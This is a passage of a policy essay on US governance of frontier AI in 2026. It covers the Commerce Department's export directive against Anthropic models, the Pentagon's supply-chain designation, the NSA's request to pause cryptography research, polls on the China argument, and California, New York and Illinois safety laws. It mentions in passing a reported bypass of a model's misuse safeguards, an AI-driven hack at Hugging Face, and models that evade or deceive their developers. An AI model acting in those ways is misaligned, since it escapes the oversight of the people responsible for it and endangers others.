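*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, shows that the directive fits the law poorly. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his directive also covered citizens of allied countries. He also cited a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology, but export law applies only if there is an export. When the user is a foreigner inside the United States, an export occurs only if the company "releases" technology to that person. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code.

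The Commerce Department could reply that access amounts to a slow release, because foreign companies can imitate a model through distillation. However, the export regulations don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable form with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The essay's comparison is persuasive, because distillation, like reconstructing code, takes a lot of effort and produces an imperfect copy.

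The administration had already abandoned the Biden-era control on model weights. That control would have given it a clearer legal category for the models, though not for access to them over the internet.

Legion Legaltech, a customer, challenged the directive in court on June 23. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not settle the question unless the government uses the power again.

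### Reasons, objections and terms

Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter, and Gizmodo notes that he didn't mention cybersecurity. Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that this weakness justified a recall. The company reviewed the report and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It also says that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying this standard to all of them would essentially stop new releases. This second point doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's tests. If every model would fail a test, failing it can't explain why the government recalled only two.

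The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

A senior official defended the directive by saying that Anthropic had responded recklessly to concerns about Fable 5 and damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A developer that dismisses a warning is a legitimate worry, even if the particular flaw is minor. But the official spoke anonymously, and the government published no account of the warning or of Anthropic's reply.

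More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Just Security mentions speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic, since the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk. Public evidence doesn't establish whether officials acted on a technical judgment, a grudge or both.

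The directive also didn't match the reported danger. An American criminal could exploit weak safeguards as easily as a foreign one, yet an export control applies only to foreigners. The directive protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality and so had to make the model unavailable to Americans too.

To end the dispute, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the closest any of CAISI's known results has come to affecting a legal restriction, though pressure from senior White House and Treasury officials may have mattered more.

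Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are secret, so Anthropic's competitors can't use them to learn what the government expects.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy in Focus, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to restrict one model while similar ones remain available. That is plausible if Anthropic was right about its competitors' models. The government could have restricted those models too, but it would then have needed a general standard.

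### OpenAI's restricted release

While Anthropic's models were restricted, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the first users of GPT-5.6. On June 27, Ruwitch and Simon (2026) described this in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* as part of a new level of government influence over AI. OpenAI then released the model only to approved customers.

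No legal order to OpenAI is publicly known, and Spencer Fane describes the government's approach as a request. OpenAI may have agreed because it thought a gradual release was sensible. But it had also just seen what could happen to a developer that lost the government's trust, so the June directive may have influenced OpenAI even though it didn't apply to the company.

The request seems to have worked much like a temporary licensing rule, because a customer needed the government's approval to get the model. Congress has never passed such a rule, and Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement in Order 14409 a few weeks earlier. Because OpenAI agreed, it had no order to challenge in court, and its rivals had no text they could read to learn when they might receive a similar request.

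### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the military keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. Just Security dates the designation to February, while Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) dates it to March.

The dispute was over Anthropic's request for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any limits, and the Pentagon then used a security power against the company.

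Courts have disagreed about whether the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk were lawful. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the rulings. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

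On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a commander who relies on a model in a crisis needs to know that the developer won't change how it behaves or switch it off. But the developer also needs some influence over the model to repair a dangerous flaw or stop the model if it escapes human control. If courts treat that influence as a threat, a supplier that builds in strong safety controls could look riskier than one that keeps no control after delivery.

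The case may also discourage other developers from asking for limits. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, October 2026) reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, ruled out Anthropic's return to the department. Michael also said, "You can't give models the control over humans." Many safety advocates would agree, and Anthropic itself had wanted to keep people in control of weapons. Michael's view that export controls can keep AI labs in line suggests that some officials see the June directive as a method they can use again.

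### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve to protect bank transfers, private messages and much else. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some widely used cryptographic systems while testing unreleased models, and told the government.

Faisal (2026) relays a New York Times report of December 3 in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. According to that report, the NSA had asked the two companies to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Four days later, a Reuters story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) added that Google had also paused. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google's research had nearly stopped in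 November, and one of them said Anthropic had been holding back since October.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They supported the government's call to move quickly to newer encryption that the discoveries don't affect, and planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But they did not mention a pause, and they warned that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

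The same day, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton wrote that the companies had committed in the White House accord to act responsibly (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). He appealed to a voluntary pledge because, as far as the public knows, no law required the companies to pause.

Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see important findings first. Another proposal would limit what commercial users could do with the models. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

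Both supporters and opponents of the pause can appeal to competition with China. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. On the other side, one of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers kept working at full speed, a two-month halt could erase about two-thirds of such a lead in this field, though it would not slow the rest of Anthropic's research by the same amount.

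The fear of theft exists partly because developers still have no general legal duty to protect their weights or research from spies. A company that the NSA trusted to keep its findings safe could continue the research with less risk, so a binding security standard might be a better response than a pause.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" through private scrutiny, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or explain what legal power officials used. If the report is right, the government already runs something close to a licensing system for some releases, and officials have constrained developers on security grounds more often than the public record shows.

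### Four interventions compared

| Question | June directive | GPT-5.6 request | Supply-chain designation | Cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Anthropic | No one by law; OpenAI agreed | Military buyers and contractors, at Anthropic's expense | No one by law; three companies reportedly agreed |
| What must they do? | Get a license before foreign nationals use two models | Limit the first release to approved customers | Keep Anthropic's products out of covered contracts | Pause research and limit further work to a small team |
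| Which dangers are covered? | Unspecified national security concerns; reportedly weak safeguards | No published list | A supplier's influence over military AI | Attacks on encryption and theft of findings |
| Who checks? | Commerce | Officials who screen customers | The Pentagon, subject to court review | The NSA |
| What follows a breach? | Civil or criminal penalties under export law | No known legal penalty | Loss of contracts | No known legal penalty |
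| How easily can it be withdrawn? | By letter, as on June 30; Commerce can also reimpose it | Whenever officials choose | By the Pentagon or a court | Whenever the NSA chooses |

The June directive meets this discussion's definition of a binding rule, because Anthropic could not decline it and faced penalties for disobeying. It was stricter than anything in Order 14409. But it bound one company for less than three weeks, and neither Anthropic nor its competitors could have read the standard in advance. Securitization theory predicts this kind of fast, secret executive action.

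The designation has lasted longer and has gone through the courts, but it does not require Anthropic to make its models safer. In the other two cases, officials got cooperation that no known legal duty required.

### Do fast-moving dangers require discretion?

Defenders of these interventions can argue that published rules are too slow. A company can release a model to millions of people in an afternoon, while a federal agency may take a year to write a regulation. Officials also can't always explain an emergency order without telling attackers where to look.

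The cryptography case supports this argument best. The companies reported their discoveries privately, which gave the government time to prepare a warning before attackers knew about them. Even the general warning in early December caused confusion and a steep fall in bitcoin's price. A public hearing on the details could have done more damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. VandeHei calls the private coordination "smart, proactive thinking".

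Critics doubt that secrecy will work for long. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". The US government tried to control advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and failed. Clearance rules could also exclude the many foreign experts at American AI companies, and some cryptographers might lose access to their own work. These objections are stronger against a permanent restriction than against a few weeks of secrecy while defenders prepare.

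The June directive is harder to defend on grounds of speed. Even if officials needed to act within 90 minutes, they had the next 18 days to publish a standard and hear Anthropic's evidence. They could have withheld the technical details of the safeguard weakness while explaining how serious a weakness must be to justify a recall.

Congress could let the government act just as quickly, while leaving less to officials' judgment, by passing the emergency provisions of the FRONTIER Act. If Anthropic was right that other public models had the same abilities, the government would have had trouble showing the "imminent catastrophic risk" that the bill requires for a suspension.

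Just Security partly excuses the Commerce Department on the grounds that private directives may be the government's only tool unless it is willing to consider broader safety rules. An official who sees a real danger will probably use a poorly fitting law if the alternative is doing nothing. That helps explain the June directive, but it is a weaker reason to keep the same system for the next emergency.

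Discretion also gives people worried about AI little assurance that officials will act when they should. Lutnick can reimpose the license requirement on Anthropic's models over a small flaw, but neither he nor a successor has any duty to restrict a more dangerous model from a company on better terms with the White House.

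## Surveys and experiments: how voters and legislators respond to the China argument

Legislators who bring up China are partly guessing at what voters will accept. Polls since 2025 show that most Americans want rules on AI, but not whether mentioning China changes that support. Finding out requires an experiment in which researchers present the China argument to a randomly chosen group and withhold it from others, and very few researchers have run one.

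### What people choose when safety costs something

The most useful polls make people weigh safety rules against something else they value. Gallup ran one in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report the results in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Balara describes a Fox News poll in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), and Politico reports its own in *Poll* (2026). Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) presents a survey by his own polling firm, Change Research. The other two are *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

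| Survey | Date and sample | Choice for safety | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% to 9% |
| Balara | December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
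| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | No stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico | May 2026, people who voted for Trump in 2024 | Make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster | Develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | MAGA voters 42% to 42%; 54% of other Trump voters for safety |
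| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, 1,202 adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |

The Gallup and Fox News questions are similar, but only Fox News mentioned China. Excluding the undecided, about 90% of respondents chose rules in the Gallup poll and about 80% chose caution in the Fox News poll. If mentioning China caused the whole difference, it changed about one in ten respondents' answers. But Gallup interviewed all adults and Fox News only registered voters, and "a careful approach" is vaguer than rules, so the comparison can't establish that mentioning China made any difference.

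The gap is wider on the right. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Republicans chose rules, while in Politico's only 42% of Trump's MAGA supporters and 54% of his other voters chose safety over beating China. Trump voters and Republicans are not quite the same group, and there was a year of argument about AI between the two polls, but a gap of 25 points or more is large enough that the China wording probably explains some of it. Even so, only 13% of Trump voters told Politico that the government should leave AI to the market. In the Change Research survey, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when warned in the question that China might take the lead.

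Wording also matters because people seem readier to accept slower AI development than falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites another Politico poll, from September 2026, in which 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, yet respondents split on whether to slow down if that meant potentially falling behind. About a week later, 86% told Quinnipiac they supported safety standards that might slow AI development. Quinnipiac's question mentioned the delay but not its possible consequences.

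### How much voters care about the lead

Nearly every survey finds that Americans want to lead in AI, but the share who say so depends on the answer choices. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the Quinnipiac poll, reports that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how important it was to lead the world in AI, and 43% answered "extremely" or "very". According to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026), 37% of respondents to a RAND survey in spring 2025 called American leadership "critical".

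Most people care about the lead, but fewer than half care a great deal. In Pew's figures, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought leadership extremely or very important. Republican voters are therefore the best audience for the China argument, and their party held the White House and Congress in 2026.

Bloomberg noted that the Quinnipiac results left unclear how people ranked competition with China against safety. A poll the same week by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about both. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*,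 adds that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control. This counts against the view that a safety measure must leave out loss of control to win Republican support, at least among voters.

The public worries more about people misusing AI, the danger that security measures mostly address, than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. But voters who worry more about misuse may still want protection against both.

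### Polls that put the security argument in the question

Advocacy groups have used national security language in polls about AI safety rules. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked 750 Republican voters whether advanced AI companies should have to undergo independent audits to verify that their systems "do not pose major national security risks". In ARI's *AI Models Republican Voter Survey topline* (2026), 50% strongly supported the requirement and 35% somewhat supported it. ARI didn't ask a second sample about the same audits without the words "national security", so it is unclear whether those words contributed to the 85% support.

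A university survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), provides a rough baseline for Republicans: 53% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question mentioned neither security nor China. The two figures measure different things, though, since someone can think the government has done about enough in general and still like the idea of an audit.

Sponsors on the other side can get different results by asking a different question. America's New Majority Project, a conservative group that tests political messages, reported that a plurality of respondents thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. The group wrote that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", but it acknowledged that only a minority favored rapid development.

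Some poll questions about security offer a choice between security and commerce without mentioning safety. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,023 likely voters in June 2026 for *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). Two-thirds ranked keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries above faster innovation, while 21% preferred faster innovation. This suggests support for chip export controls and perhaps for securing model weights, but it is little evidence of whether voters would support testing models for dangers unrelated to adversaries.

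### The experiments

The closest experiment is old. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in GovAI (2019). As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, they told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

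- a National Security Council official urging heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warning that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking giving a similar warning and appealing to the good of all humanity

Everyone then rated two statements, one for more investment in military AI and one for cooperation with China even if it meant losing some of the American advantage. The message about staying ahead of China had little effect on either rating. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%.

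This is only weak evidence against the persuasiveness of the China argument. The control group had also heard about the arms race, so the experiment measured the effect of one additional message. With about 500 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about six percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers also didn't ask about rules for American companies.

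They also found that support for military investment and support for cooperation were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), because many people saw no conflict between them. Those who read Musk's warning were more likely to treat them as alternatives. Later polls, in 2025 and 2026, likewise found that Americans wanted both a lead over China in AI and safety rules. An argument that persuades them they can't have both could therefore influence them more than one that only mentions China.

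Polling on military AI hints at a race effect. Gallup found that support for the US military developing AI-enabled weapons depended on whether other nations developed them first. Voters might apply the same reasoning to safety rules and accept a limit only if China does too, but safety audits, unlike weapons, aren't meant for use against a rival.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment that showed people in seven countries packages of AI rules with randomly varied features. Respondents preferred international to national regulation, most clearly for military AI. Presenting AI as a military issue therefore doesn't necessarily make people prefer national regulation, although the results are pooled across the seven countries and the experiment did not test a message about China.

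In a simple direct test, researchers would describe one bill, such as compulsory testing before release, to four random groups. Two groups would read a safety argument for the bill, and two would read a security argument. One group in each pair would also read that the bill would help China. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect when opinion is evenly divided, each group would need about 1,570 people, or nearly 6,300 in all, about three times the size of the 2018 survey.

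### What climate experiments add

Advocates of climate policy tried a similar reframing earlier. Myers, Nisbet, Maibach and Leiserowitz (2012), in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change*, randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read a news article that presented climate change as a threat to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful. The security article may have backfired by angering people who doubted or dismissed climate change. Bernauer and McGrath (2016) tested other justifications for climate policy, including green jobs and health, and summed up the result in their title, *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*.

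The anger might not carry over to AI. Climate change already divided the parties in 2010, and a skeptic could see the security article as a trick to sell a policy he had rejected. AI divides voters much less, and a model that breaks into computer networks is a more obvious security problem than a warmer climate.

In another respect, the climate results are probably too encouraging. Readers of the security article weren't also told that cutting emissions would give an enemy a decisive advantage, but opponents of AI rules often make that argument about the rules.

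### When both sides talk about security

Framing theory holds that an argument can change opinion by making one consideration weigh more, without giving people any new facts. Most early experiments tested one frame at a time. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing arguments. They found that strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out and that repeating a weak argument did little. In later work they found that people who heard the two sides weeks apart mostly followed whichever they had heard last. How people respond after reading an argument once in a survey is therefore a poor guide to its effect in a campaign, where the last message before a vote may count for more than the first.

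Voters want both the lead and the rules, which is roughly what this theory would predict if both arguments are strong. The polls are less consistent with Abiri's claim that the security framing is "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", since most of the public resists it. Voters also don't behave as securitization theory would predict for an audience that accepts a threat. In Gallup's polling, 85% said a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, but 80% still wanted to keep safety rules.

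Given the same numbers, advocates of reframing have little to gain from the general public. If 80% already support safety rules, a perfect argument could add at most 20 points. Support has more room to grow among Trump's MAGA supporters, and perhaps among the legislators who depend on them.

### Legislators and their staff

The best experiment on politicians suggests that China gets their attention, but no more than other subjects do. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and an AI think tank sent each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, report that a story raised engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the think tank. In both parties, a story about competition with China did about as well as one about a man wrongly arrested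 because of facial recognition software.

Engagement here meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar. A legislator might click on a story about China to find reasons to oppose regulation. The emails also went to state legislators rather than members of Congress, a year before ChatGPT was released.

Early on, members of Congress who discussed AI mentioned international competition, including with China, less often than ethics or innovation. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined 1,477 messages about AI that members posted on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. About 13% mentioned international competition, compared with 28% for ethics and 28% for innovation. Public attention to AI tended to come before attention in Congress, but only when people discussed AI in general or its economic side. Public discussion of ethics showed no such pattern, so large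 majorities for safety may not be enough to move Congress.

In Punchbowl News' *Canvass AI*, a survey of Capitol Hill staff from about 2024, 43% expected Congress to pass legislation on competition with China that year, and 13% expected it to regulate AI. That fits Samm Sacks's remark to Transformer about the power of the word China. But staff who expected a China bill were probably thinking of tariffs or export controls, and the survey had no question about whether an AI safety rule would do better if presented as a way to compete with China.

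Studies of what legislators say can't settle the matter either. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. This kind of work can identify the stories witnesses tell, but it can't show whether a senator would have voted differently without them. Roll Call reported in April 2026 that both parties were using the race with China to justify very different policies.

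By then, party had become a better guide to a member's position. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* describes a database of members' statements and bills, in which Democrats mostly wanted more guardrails and Republicans mostly favored a hands-off approach. Republican voters support rules much more than Republican members do.

Legislators may be able to ignore voters' views on AI policy because few people vote on it alone and neither party has a clear advantage on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month found a small Republican lead on the issue.

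## Comparison: state laws passed without the China argument, and its use against rules

Unlike Congress, California, New York and Illinois have imposed duties on frontier developers, with penalties for violations. Supporters of these laws said little about rivalry with China, while opponents of state regulation cited it often.

### California's SB 53

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, sponsored by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener based SB 53 on their report. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

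The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has two tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If someone faces imminent death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

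A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- explain in the framework how it sets risk thresholds, secures unreleased weights and manages the dangers of using models internally
- publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new model
- regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use

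A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties but face no fine for violating them.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms as the later FRONTIER Act, and includes a model that evades its developer's control. But its definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. Stolen weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury, so if a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model and no one was hurt, the company would not have to report it under that clause. Lawmakers trying to win over China hawks probably would not have left that gap.

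An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly independent audits, which the enacted text lacks, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

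### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required outside audits, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The invented statute at the start of this discussion lacked a duty like this ban on release.

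Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

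The amendments replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act has no outside audits or whistleblower protection and lowers the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Legislators replaced the computing-power test for large developers with a revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says this change narrowed the group with the heaviest duties.

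New York kept some features that California's law lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers will pay for that oversight through assessments. The office could make the law stricter without another vote in the legislature, or it could do very little.

### Illinois and the audit laws of 2026

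On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that it goes beyond the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The revenue threshold for large developers is again $500 million.

The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The audit and framework duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three states have nonetheless created a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) put the three states' share of the American AI market at about 40%.

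California returned to auditing in September, when Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. Like Connecticut and Virginia, it now has a state-recognized framework for AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). That same week, the heads of the largest AI companies endorsed self-regulation at the White House.

### How supporters argued for the laws

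SB 53 never mentions China. Its text refers to national security only as a reason to withhold information from the public. The findings do mention ordinary security threats, listing AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks alongside loss of control. The bill refers to competition in local terms, claiming that California leads the world in AI.

Wiener's main theme was transparency. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Senator Scott Wiener, 2025), he adopted the experts' motto, "trust, but verify". Ronald Reagan made that phrase famous in arms talks with the Soviet Union, but Wiener applied it to companies in his own state. Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. According to MeriTalk SLG, Pritzker's office called Illinois's law the country's strongest framework for AI accountability.

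Hochul weakened her state's bill and gave vagueness as her reason. A governor doesn't need the race argument to cut a bill back.

### The six questions

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Federal measures in force, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | No developer in general; Pentagon contractors once the rules exist |
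| What must they do? | Publish and follow a framework; report on models and incidents | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing, unless they volunteer or sell to the government |
| Which dangers are covered? | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | Much the same | Mainly cyberattacks, weapons and theft |
| Who checks? | The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | CAISI, the NSA and the Pentagon, each for its own program |
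| What follows a breach? | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Loss of contracts at most |
| How easily can it be withdrawn? | By the legislature, or by federal preemption | The same | Mostly by the president or an agency |

Illinois's answers are close to California's, except that independent auditors join the list of those who check.

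The states did better than the federal government on the first, third and fifth questions. Their laws cover loss of control, and developers in the top tier can't opt out. But none of the three laws lets officials stop a release, whereas the Commerce Department stopped one of Anthropic's in an afternoon.

The laws also let companies write many of their own rules. Khlaaf and Myers West object to safety thresholds for the same reason. This gives companies an incentive to promise less, so that they have fewer commitments to break. SB 53 limits this by listing the subjects a framework must cover and by making a company publish its reasons for any material change. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nonetheless considers compulsory transparency the right place to start, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. Ziosi and colleagues likewise defend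 SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, which they say should follow.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In principle, an agency could therefore exempt a supplier from part of the law through the terms of a purchase contract, without a vote in Congress.

Legislators in California and New York gave up audits, large fines and liability but kept the range of dangers their bills covered. The federal security measures, by contrast, mostly lost the duties they would have imposed, and several also dropped loss of control from the dangers they covered.

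### Enforcement so far

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53, but Pho writes that the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The part of the definition that covers loss of control applies only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

OpenAI had once opposed SB 53 but then asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents while they were still in training or evaluation. OpenAI proposed counting conduct as a serious incident if it could get past another party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's systems.

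In September, a nonprofit called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had promised in its published framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project's charge was that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and pointed to assessments under a separate framework, which doesn't cover loss of control.

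If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted one violation for each model, the fines would total at most $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, three breaches lasting 100 days could cost $300 million.

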